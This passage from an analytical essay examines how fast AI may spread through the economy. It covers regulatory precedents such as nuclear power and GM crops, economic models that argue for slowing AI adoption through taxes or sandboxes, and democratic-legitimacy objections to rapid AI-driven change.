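Figures from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the expectation of slow adoption so far. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that they used it in between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. This is consistent with the estimate above that AI was used in about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026.

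Doctors have also been cautious about using AI for diagnosis. A majority told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included having software type up dictated notes. According to AI as Normal Technology, the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this caution to malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation. That seems plausible, though doctors might be just as careful without these constraints.

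OpenAI's "thinking" models reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, under 1% of free users and under 7% of paying users used them on a given day, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher. This delay came from habit rather than law, and it ended once users no longer had to choose the better model themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began switching to the thinking model automatically, and use rose dramatically.

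Low use today is also weak evidence about use in ten years. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. A quantity that doubles every year looks small for most of its history. If AI were used in 1.4% of work and that share doubled every year, it would pass 40% in five years. If it doubled every four years, the same rise would take about twenty. We cannot yet tell from the adoption figures which path AI is on, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that its effects will take decades rests more on the history of electricity and computers than on data about AI.

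### Technologies that regulation slowed

Governments have held back particular technologies for decades, but in the best-known cases demand was also weak, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the rules caused.

American nuclear power is the usual example. American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled roughly half. None ordered in the late 1970s ever produced power. The two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $14 billion. The AI newsletter Interconnects warns that a public backlash could send AI down the same path.

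Regulators contributed to the high cost of American nuclear plants by changing safety requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. But demand for electricity, which had grown by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil shock, grew by only 2% or 3% a year afterwards, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones. Interest rates also rose steeply, and American utilities built many different designs. At Vogtle, construction began before the detailed design was complete. South Korea also has nuclear safety rules, but it built the same few designs repeatedly and controlled its costs much better.

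Genetically modified crops in Europe are a stronger case. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize. At its peak in 2013, they planted about 150,000 hectares of it, less than a thousandth of the world's area of modified crops. In the United States, modified varieties make up more than 90% of maize and soybeans. European shoppers also opposed modified foods after the scandal over infected beef in the 1990s, and supermarkets stopped stocking them. In 2012 the German company BASF stopped selling a modified potato in Europe that regulators had already approved, because too few farmers, consumers and politicians would accept it. Although the rules kept modified crops out of nearly all European fields, the crops still enter the food supply, because Europe imports tens of millions of tonnes of soy a year for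 animal feed, most of it genetically modified.

The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in April 1973 because of the noise of sonic booms. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy Concorde three months before the ban. Concorde could still fly over the ocean, but only 14 entered airline service, and each burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. The ban may have done most of its damage later, by removing the overland routes that could have paid for a better aircraft. Nobody can measure that damage, because no company built one.

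Like nuclear power, genetically modified crops and supersonic airliners had good substitutes, since farmers could plant ordinary seed and travelers could take slower planes. The three cases show that rules can hold back a technology for decades when few people badly want it. They are much weaker evidence about AI that could do most work, and none was large enough to show up in a country's growth rate.

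### Ways round the obstacles

Firms can often reorganise a job so that the protected part shrinks. A reader of AI as Normal Technology described someone who had a chatbot prepare a legal document and then paid a lawyer a fraction of the usual fee to check it. The lawyer still did the part that needed a licence, but that part was much smaller. Curl and colleagues accept that AI will probably make simple work with no opposing side, such as wills, cheaper. This kind of change reduces *f* in the formula. If the protected share fell from 25% to 10% of tasks, with σ at 1/2, the possible rise in output would go from 16-fold to 100-fold.

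Medical regulation has similar gaps. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American drugs and medical devices, has no authority over administrative software, wellness apps or many of the tools that help doctors make decisions, according to Stanford Medicine (2025). A chatbot that offers mental health support can reach millions of people without anyone having to prove that it works. Traditional trials are also poorly suited to AI, because developers may update a sepsis-prediction tool every week, and the version being tested may have been replaced by the time the trial ends. Requiring full trials would stop most such tools, but without that requirement a regulator would have little control over them.

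Organisational habit is easier to get round than law, because new firms can take customers from old ones that don't change. If firms built around AI began with 1% of a market and doubled their share every two years, they would have half of it in a little over eleven years. That is quick by historical standards, but it would still spread the gain over a decade or more. In licensed professions, the law can also keep such firms out, as the ownership rules for law firms do.

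Governments may also relax rules that become expensive, as Besiroglu argued against Clancy. During the pandemic, for example, American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. New vaccines had usually taken years. Regulators still required trials, but companies ran stages of testing at the same time instead of one after another, and governments paid for factories before the results were in.

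In more ordinary circumstances, rules have lasted long after their drawbacks became clear. Pethokoukis, in *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI*, gives the example of the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, begun in 1967 and finished only in 1979, after environmental reviews and the discovery of an endangered fish, the snail darter. Congress eventually exempted the dam, but Pethokoukis complains that half a century later it has barely changed the environmental review law, which dates from 1970 and still delays power lines. In June 2025, President Trump ordered an end to the ban on supersonic flight over land, 52 years after it began. Legislators seem readier to grant an exception for one visible project than to rewrite a general rule that burdens everyone a little at a time.

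Clancy expects governments to update their rules for AI eventually, but through slow and messy democratic politics. He also sees something circular in Besiroglu's reply, in which governments give up their rules because AI has become enormously valuable. AI might never become that valuable if the rules and other bottlenecks stayed in place. This objection is strongest where growth needs permission at every step. It is weaker where AI can first show its value in unregulated work, as it already does in software, and the firms that profit can then press for access to regulated work.

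If the rules did give way late and all at once, output could jump. Suppose AI could already do 90% of tasks while the law reserved 25% for people, again with σ at 1/2. Output could rise about sixfold once the law changed. If the rise took two years, the economy would grow by about 150% a year. Rules meant to protect patients or clients don't provide for phasing in such a gain, and nobody is responsible for tracking the potential gain as it grows.

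## The economic case for slowing adoption on purpose

In several recent models of AI and automation, firms adopt the technology too quickly, even though each firm makes a sensible decision, because part of the cost falls on other people (an externality). That cost may be damage that nobody can undo, sales that other firms lose, or hardship for workers who have no savings to live on while they look for new jobs. Economists usually have the opposite worry, that useful technologies spread too slowly because the people who invent and test them keep only part of the benefit. But if the costs to others are large enough, a government could make people better off by slowing adoption on purpose, beyond whatever delay existing rules already cause.

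### Waiting to find out whether a technology is harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether or when the new technology will turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the industries already using it will be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

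Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk of one, so waiting provides information. An industry should adopt AI once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss, which depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the industry is to be stuck with AI, and how much that would cost. The safest industries should therefore adopt AI first and the most dangerous ones last.

In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and people discount future income at 4% a year. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is harmful, in which case the harm takes twenty years to appear on average. Half of the industries using it would then be stuck, with yearly damage of between one and five times their output. Their formula gives these results for a technology that improves by 2.6% a year and for one that improves by 3.8%:

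| Years since the technology arrived | Share of industries that should use it (2.6% a year) | Share of industries that should use it (3.8% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

After the first two decades or so, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. For example, an AI system that writes better also writes better disinformation. Another is that most of the technology's value lies in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it, while permanent damage could outweigh it. This result holds only if the damage is larger than what the technology produces. Otherwise, faster improvement is a reason to adopt faster.

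This result is hard to apply to explosive growth because the formula works only if the technology improves more slowly than people discount the future. If it improved by 30% a year, the formula would give future output infinite value. The model also understates the harm of delay, because it counts benefits as income to a household that lives forever. If a cure arrives ten years late, that household loses ten years of benefit, but real patients die in the meantime. On the other hand, the household is indifferent to risk, so it is probably too willing to accept a chance of disaster.

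### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm becomes known with time alone, however few industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about the harm by using the technology. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before AI is on the market. If Gans is right, a government learns nothing about the harm by delaying adoption.

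His model has two periods, and the more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, with a 30% chance of also causing damage of 3. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If firms can easily stop using AI, the best policy is to adopt it fully at once. The expected gain in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1, and by the end of it the government knows whether to continue. Full adoption would be worthwhile even if the chance of harm were 48%, because learning whether AI is harmful would be worth more than the expected loss in the first period.

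With the same numbers, the best level of adoption in the first period changes to 59% if firms can't switch back. If the government instead learned only from laboratory tests, which had an even chance of revealing any harm before the second period, it would be best to adopt nothing in the first. So Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is mostly about facts, and the facts probably differ from one harm to another. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people write malicious software, but not what AI will do to wages.

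Small trials might provide some of the information without the risk of getting stuck with the technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest adopting it in a few industries as an experiment. Trials would work best for detecting harms that show up locally, such as errors in medical care. A trial in one town would reveal little about what happens when every employer in the country automates at once.

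### Why one rule for every industry is not enough

Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt too early because they consider only the damage they would suffer themselves. A Pigouvian tax, set equal to the harm an activity does to others, would correct this. The right rate is higher in industries where switching back is harder and where firms ignore more of the damage.

The right tax rate is also very sensitive to the pace of improvement. In the example above, suppose an industry's firms ignore yearly damage equal to the industry's output. The initial tax should be 36% of output if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and 250%, which amounts to a ban, if it improves by 3.8%. A regulator who misjudged the pace by about one percentage point could set a tax seven times too high or too low.

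A single tax rate for all industries would be simpler, but it cannot change the order in which they adopt AI. The firms with the least to lose would still go first, and they may be the ones that do the most damage to others. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be a disaster for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A hospital that adopts a faulty system bears more of the cost itself, through lawsuits and lost business. A uniform tax high enough to delay the social media company would delay the hospital even longer.

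Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest combining a tax with what they call a regulatory sandbox. Industries where AI could do little damage would be free to adopt it, while the others would have to wait until a set date. Regulators would need to know roughly which uses are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think it is reasonable to assume they would, since the European Union's AI Act already sorts uses by risk.

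### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a different externality, which arises even if AI is perfectly safe. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces the sales of other firms. They use these symbols:

- *N* is the number of identical firms in an industry.
- α is the share of its jobs that a firm automates.
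- *s* is the saving on each automated job, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. Automating a share α of jobs costs an extra *k*α²/2 per job.
- ℓ is the spending that the industry loses when a firm automates one job. It equals λ(1 − η)*w*, where *w* is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits.

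All firms sell the same product at the same price, so they share any loss of spending equally. A firm that automates one more job saves *s*, but its own sales fall by only ℓ/*N*. The other firms bear the rest. For each job the firm started with, automation changes its profit by

*s*α − ℓᾱ − *k*α²/2

where ᾱ is the average automation rate in the industry. The firm's own decision moves that average by only 1/*N* as much as it moves α. Automating slightly more therefore adds *s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α to profit, and the firm stops when this reaches zero:

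α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of spending and stop at

α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*

A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) on each automated job makes each firm pay for the losses it causes the others, so a firm acting in its own interest chooses the level of automation that is best for all the firms together.

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs half as much as a worker, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and they recover a fifth of any lost pay. Then *s* = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.4. With *N* = 10 and *k* = 1, each firm automates 0.5 − 0.04 = 46% of its jobs, while the joint optimum is 0.5 − 0.4 = 10%. The corrective tax is 36% of a wage for each automated job.

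The firms lose too. When they each automate 46% of their jobs, each firm's profit is lower than before AI by 6% of a wage for every job it started with. If they each automated 10%, profits would be slightly higher than before AI. But each firm does better by automating 46% whatever the others do, so a promise to automate less would not last.

Competition makes the problem worse in this model. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of spending, so it would automate only 10% of jobs. Two firms would each automate 30%, and a hundred firms nearly 50%.

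Some popular remedies have no effect on the automation rate. A tax on profits takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. A universal basic income, paid equally to everyone, adds the same amount to spending however many jobs firms automate. Retraining and wage insurance help because they raise η, the share of lost pay that workers recover. Raising that share from 20% to 60% would cut the gap between the market outcome and the joint optimum from 36 to 18 percentage points. If workers recovered all their lost pay, the gap would disappear, and if their new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little.

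### Whether other spending would replace the workers' spending

The simple version of the model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the result holds when they relax this assumption. With the numbers above, each firm would still automate 43% of its jobs if owners spent half of their profits this way, and 36% if they spent 80%.

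Monetary policy is a bigger challenge to the argument, because the model has no central bank. If a central bank kept total spending constant by cutting interest rates whenever layoffs reduced it, automation would cost other firms nothing. The market outcome and the joint optimum would both be 50%. A basic income fails in the model because it is fixed in advance, but a central bank can respond to layoffs as they happen. Central banks stabilize spending imperfectly, especially when interest rates are already near zero, so some of the externality could remain.

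The size of the effect also depends on what counts as an industry. The gap of 36 percentage points assumes that people spend half their income on the products of ten firms, which few do. If they spent 5%, the gap would be less than 4 points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs also reduce spending in every other industry, so a model of one industry understates the problem. That is a fair point, but the argument is then about the whole economy, where owners' spending and monetary policy matter most.

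Another weakness is that the model counts the money earned in profits and wages but not the benefit to buyers of lower prices. In its simple version, firms produce as much as before and sell all of it, so a loss of spending only lowers the price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates consumers' gains when AI also raises output.

They say that the clearest evidence for their theory would be falling profits during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms, but that too few workers have been displaced so far to test this. The model therefore describes a possible problem and does not show that firms are automating too much today.

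### Workers who cannot borrow or retrain quickly

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that there is a case for slowing automation even when firms have enough customers. In their model, workers whose occupation is automated have to wait for a chance to move to another, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and are 18% less productive afterwards. They expect to earn more once they have moved, but can't borrow against those earnings, so money is worth more to them now than later. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, because they compare present and future profits at the market interest rate.

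Beraja and Zorzi fit the model to the automation of routine American jobs since 1980. Without intervention, it takes 16 years for half of the eventual automation to happen. The best policy stretches this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of consuming 0.80% more throughout their lives. By the same measure, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%.

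That gain is small and sensitive to how the economists build the model. Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 draft of the same paper put it at 4%, twenty times as much. The gain could be larger with AI, since in their experiments it grew when wages in automated and other jobs diverged faster than they did historically. But the cost of delay would also be larger. In the published model, automation raises consumption by only 5.3% over forty years, so waiting a year costs very little. In an economy growing by 30% a year, a one-year delay would leave income 23% lower than it would otherwise be.

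Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar result with a different model, fitted to the same estimates of how routine workers' wages changed. They estimate that only 2.7% of American workers in routine jobs moved to unaffected work each year. At that pace, half of them would take about 26 years to leave. The workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000. In their model, the best policy would have been a tax of 7.5% to 10% on automation technology from 1985 to 1995, then gradually lowered to about 1% by 2020.

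Lehr and Restrepo apply the same method to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. They calculate that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place ten years later. The rapid cut would have made sense if 20% of affected workers could move each year, but only about 3% did. An economy may therefore adjust far more slowly than governments or firms can change course, at least where workers have to find new occupations.

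### Taxing the use of AI or slowing its improvement

Lehr and Restrepo argue for slowing the adoption of automation, but not for slowing technical progress. A small tax on the use of machines prevents automation only in tasks where a machine would have saved very little, so the economy loses little output and the government has revenue to share out. Slower progress makes every machine less productive, including those that save a great deal, and raises no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo find no overall gain from slower progress in automation, even without a tax. Once the best tax is in place, faster progress always raises welfare in their model, because the government can use the tax to slow adoption.

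When firms are only just willing to automate a task, doing so adds little to productivity but still displaces workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that this justifies an extra tax on automation. They calculate that cutting taxes on labour, or combining lower capital taxes with a tax on automation, would raise employment much more than the general cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and 2018.

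These results suggest that a government worried only about workers' incomes should restrain the adoption of AI and leave its development alone. They don't cover dangers from more capable AI itself, because the technology in these models can't cause a disaster. A tax on use would also do little to prevent an overhang.

### Whether an economy has a maximum useful rate of change

Some supporters of a slowdown argue that an economy can usefully absorb new technology only up to a certain rate. People take years to finish a degree or change careers, companies take years to reorganise, and voters can replace a government only every few years. They conclude that if a second wave of technology arrives before people have adjusted to the first, it brings more disruption but no more benefit. On this view, an AI system released three months after its predecessor is worth no more to society than the same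 system released five years after it.

Faster progress does bring some benefits. Someone who uses AI to write software benefits from a better system on the day it comes out. Firms can also skip generations of technology, as many poorer countries did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landline networks. Adjusting to two systems released close together may therefore cost little more than adjusting to the second one alone.

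Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, develops a more careful version in which speed has benefits as well as costs. In the model, machines eventually take over a fixed share of jobs, and adoption follows an S-shaped curve. The share of workers who lose their jobs each year peaks at a quarter of the share of jobs eventually automated, multiplied by the speed of adoption. If machines eventually take over 40% of jobs and adoption takes 22 years to go from 10% to 90% complete, at most 2% of the workforce loses its jobs in any one year. If adoption takes a little over four years, the peak is 10%.

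In Levy Yeyati's model, displaced workers wait for retraining, and the more of them arrive at once, the more give up and leave the labour force for good. Firms do not take this into account, so they adopt AI faster than is best for society. Levy Yeyati concludes that the best speed of adoption is slower than the market's but well above zero. Better retraining raises that speed because more people can find new work before they give up, so a government that expands retraining should also allow faster adoption.

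The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people who give up looking for work never return. Levy Yeyati cites some evidence of lasting damage from research on American regions that faced competition from Chinese imports, where employment and wages stayed lower for more than a decade and many people stopped looking for work. The recent fall in the American labour force looks similar, but AI is unlikely to be the main cause because it does so little of the country's work.

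In the model, faster adoption brings forward a fixed gain in output but never increases it, which makes the model a poor guide to explosive growth in this respect. If AI and robots produced more AI and robots, as in the growth models described earlier, early adoption would also add to later growth, so slowing it would lose more output than the model shows.

### Slowing adoption or compensating workers

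Most of the models about workers' incomes depend on governments being unable to compensate people directly. Lehr and Restrepo say that if a government could send money to exactly the workers displaced by technology, it would have no reason to tax the technology. Beraja and Zorzi agree that sufficient transfers would solve the problem they describe.

Gulf Today's *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake* (2026), an opinion article, argues for compensating workers through a better safety net, more generous tax treatment of retraining, reforms to unemployment insurance and a larger earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* models compensation in an economy where most voters are workers. It finds that the best long-run policy for them is to tax capital more heavily than labour and transfer the extra revenue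 to workers.

Experience with targeted compensation is discouraging. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme supports workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, but officials have to decide who qualifies, which is slow and subjective. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar of wages lost to Chinese competition, payments under the programme rose by less than one cent. Deciding who has lost a job because of AI is probably even harder, since an employer may cut staff for several reasons at once.

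Compensating workers on the necessary scale would also be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that giving workers in automated jobs the same benefit as the automation tax they study would cost about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022.

Explosive growth would make both problems easier to solve. The $1.1 trillion is about 16% of one year's wages in the model, and a single year of 30% growth would add at least 30% of a year's wages to national income. The bill would rise if AI displaced more people, but so would the income available to pay it. If most people had lost a job to AI, governments would also have less need to identify them, because a payment to everyone would reach nearly all of them. So the faster growth is, the weaker the case for slowing adoption only to protect workers' incomes, provided the government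 can tax the new income and start paying people quickly.

Compensation does much less to address the harms that concern Acemoglu and Lensman. Payments can replace lost wages, but they can't repair the damage disinformation does to a democracy or free an industry from a technology it can no longer give up.

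## The argument that rapid change without public consent is illegitimate

Economists who favour slower adoption argue that it would protect people from harm. Some critics of AI companies would object to rapid change even if it made everyone richer, because the people who have to live with it never agreed to it. Their concern is democratic legitimacy, which requires that the people subject to a decision or power have authorised it and can contest it through fair procedures.

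These critics make at least four separate arguments, about consent, the time democracy needs, the influence people get from their work, and the ability of later voters to undo a decision. Not all of these are arguments against speed.

### A change that nobody authorised

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds all humans at practically all mental work. The prohibition would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Its supporters include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*,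 2025). By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

The condition of public buy-in would apply even after scientists had solved the safety problem. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, gives the reason in a press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Tristan Harris, a campaigner on technology, complains in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* that six people are deciding the future of eight billion. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

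1. People are entitled to a say in decisions that greatly affect their lives.
2. Building AI that can do most work would greatly affect nearly everyone.
3. The heads of a few companies are making that decision without asking anyone else.
4. The change is therefore illegitimate unless the public approves it.

Philosophers call the first premise the all-affected principle. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies it to AI, drawing on the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas. The paper concludes that citizens must be able to deliberate on what data AI systems use, what goals the systems have and how people can get redress.

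The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to defend in this simple form. In Robert Nozick's counterexample, four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice greatly affects all four, but that doesn't entitle any of them to a vote. Robert Goodin pointed out that almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so the principle would let nearly everyone in the world vote on nearly everything. A narrower principle gives people a say only over power they are subject to, such as a law they must obey. By that standard, a company doesn't need the public's permission to sell a product nobody has to buy.

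No country held a referendum on electricity, cars or the shipping container, though they changed how nearly everyone lived. *Crossed Wires* describes the usual defence of innovation without a vote: companies make products, customers decide whether they are worth the price, and governments occasionally ban something harmful. This defence is weak for automation, because a translator whose clients switch to AI has not chosen to buy anything. Hand weavers did not choose the power loom either, so anyone who accepts the power loom but rejects AI-driven growth has to explain what makes AI different.

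In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) lists four differences between AI and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. AI takes over mental work, so displaced workers may not have more demanding jobs to move up to. It can do a much wider range of tasks. It matters to national security even in peacetime. And a few companies can supply the whole world with it over the internet.

The last difference is the most relevant to consent. Carvalho argues that if a handful of companies supplied much of the world's mental labour, they could cut off a country's access to it, which would be something like calling a national strike. People would then be subject to the companies' decisions in much the way they are subject to a law, and the narrower principle would apply. This depends on the market staying concentrated, because a company has little power over customers who can easily switch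 to an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

Elected governments could also have stopped the companies, so perhaps voters have authorised the change by electing politicians who let it happen. This reply works best for Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population and elect the legislature with the most power over the leading companies. Most other people cannot vote for any government that could stop those companies, although their governments can regulate how AI is used within their borders.

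The statement does not say how anyone would establish public buy-in. An opinion poll can show what people think, but it does not authorise anything. *Crossed Wires* calls for a vote on AI but admits to having "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, describes it in the press release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the scientific condition well, but safety measures alone would not satisfy the requirement for public buy-in.

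The consent argument is about who decides and doesn't directly concern speed. Voters could approve growth of 30% a year, and companies could impose a much slower change without asking anyone. The prohibition in the statement might not slow the economy much. The AI Futures Project's plan, for example, would hold back the prohibited kind of AI for years while allowing explosive growth.

### Laws that take longer to make than to become outdated

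The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa and the American political theorist William Scheuerman base a different objection on the idea that modern societies are speeding up. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), Scheuerman adopts Rosa's distinction between three kinds of acceleration: technology changes faster, everyday life becomes more hurried, and the structure of society changes faster. As an example of the third, many people now change occupation several times in their lives, whereas people once did the same work as their parents and grandparents.

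Rosa thinks economic and technological change has become so fast that democratic institutions can "no longer effectively" steer it. He calls the gap between the pace of politics and the pace of everything else desynchronisation. The argument can be set out like this:

1. A law is legitimate only if people with different views, or their representatives, have had time to debate it.
2. Laws go out of date as the economy changes.
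3. If the economy changes fast enough, a law will be out of date before the debate is over. The legislature then has to skip the debate, leave the matter to the executive or do nothing.
4. In such an economy, the public no longer governs.

Suppose a law works well until the economy is 50% larger than when legislators began drafting it. At 2% annual growth, that takes about twenty years. At 30%, it takes about eighteen months, so a law that needed two years to pass would be out of date before it took effect. Elections would have the same problem, because output would more than double between one and the next.

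However, the size of the economy is a crude measure of how quickly a law goes out of date. A law against fraud works much the same in an economy ten times as large, while a rule about which AI systems need testing can become outdated within months even at today's growth rates. Legislators can also write laws that adjust automatically, as many countries do when they raise tax thresholds in line with inflation. The argument is strongest for detailed rules about things that keep changing in kind, not just in size.

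Scheuerman expects rapid change to shift power towards presidents and ministers. Liberal thinkers since Montesquieu have wanted legislatures to be slow, and Alexander Hamilton wrote in the *Federalist Papers* that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". He wanted the executive to be one person, who could act quickly and in secret. If an economy constantly needs quick decisions, the executive is the branch best equipped to make them. Some of this shift happened long before AI. Scheuerman argues in *Globalization and Exceptional Powers* that almost everywhere in the advanced liberal world, parliaments lost power in the twentieth century while executives gained loosely defined powers to make law.

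Scheuerman acknowledges that only systematic research could show whether acceleration caused this. Two world wars and the growth of the welfare state are other plausible causes. In *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a research plan on the subject, the political scientist van Kersbergen calls the theory of social acceleration rich but says it "lacks causal and empirical precision".

The theory is also hard to apply to explosive growth, because Rosa and Scheuerman were writing about rich economies that grew by 2% or 3% a year. If democracies had already lost control at that pace, it is unclear how much worse 30% would be. If they had not, the theory is wrong about how much speed democracy can take, and it contains no other estimate of the limit.

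Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and ‘Slow Democracy’*, denies that speed and loss of control necessarily go together. Governments struggle with population ageing and global warming, which are slow, but can regulate some investment decisions that companies make very quickly. Slow problems can be hard, but that does not show that a government would cope equally well with the same problem if it had less time. Population ageing would be much harder to manage if it happened in three years instead of thirty.

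Democratic institutions might also become faster. Scheuerman points out that legislators once spent weeks travelling to meet, whereas huge numbers of people can now exchange views almost instantly. The executive is slower than Hamilton imagined, because its many agencies often compete. AI could help further by summarising evidence and drafting laws, but it could do less to shorten the time people need to live with a change before they can judge it.

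One of the reforms Scheuerman discusses would still be slow compared with rapid AI-driven growth. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a simpler way of amending the American constitution, in which a re-elected president would propose an amendment, Congress would ratify it, and voters would approve it in referendums at the next two presidential elections. The last vote would come eight years after the president's re-election, by which time an economy growing 30% a year would be about eight times as large.

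Of the four arguments, this one is the most direct objection to speed itself. It would apply even if everyone had voted for explosive growth and shared equally in the proceeds, because voters could not keep control of what they had chosen. But it supports slowing the economy only to the extent that institutions cannot catch up.

Rosa's view is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that six people are deciding for everyone. In an interview (Torres and Rosa, 2021), he calls acceleration a "structural requirement" of modern capitalist societies, which need growth and innovation every year to maintain their institutions. If he is right, giving the public control of the AI companies would not remove the pressure to grow, because the public would still rely on growth to pay for pensions and hospitals.

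### Influence that depends on being needed

People also influence their governments because governments need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this need has done much to keep states, economies and cultures serving human interests, and that AI could remove it. For governments, the argument is:

1. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need their taxes, their work and their cooperation.
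2. If AI and robots did most of the work, governments would need much less from citizens.
3. Votes and legal rights protect people less well when the government does not need them.
4. People could therefore lose control of their governments even if elections continued.

Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They also point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, a risk that a government with automated forces would not face.

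Employment taxes give some idea of how much governments depend on workers. According to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, they made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in the United Kingdom. If labour's share of American income fell from 60% to 45%, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the American figure would drop to about 53%, assuming that tax rates stayed the same and all other revenue came from capital. The government would still depend heavily on workers, so workers would lose all their leverage only in a much more automated economy than that.

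A state-paid income might make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who live on such payments have lost their economic influence over the state and that the state has gained economic influence over them. Carvalho describes a possibility he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which elites no longer need workers and so have no reason to support a basic income.

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, a summary of their *Journal of Democracy* article, describe a more familiar danger, in which inequality gives the rich more political influence and makes everyone else more discontented. Both effects weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy is less able to reduce inequality. Existing inequality is enough to start this loop, even if no one becomes economically useless. Their remedies include stronger unions, competition law, public funding of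 election campaigns and taxes that no longer favour machines over workers. The tax change might slow automation somewhat, but the programme's main purpose is to share out income and political influence.

Two cases give good reason to doubt that people lose political power as soon as they stop being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few politicians in rich democracies dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Norway has large oil revenues and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Neither case is decisive, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes wages. But both suggest that established voting rights can protect people for a long time, especially if those rights predate the new wealth.

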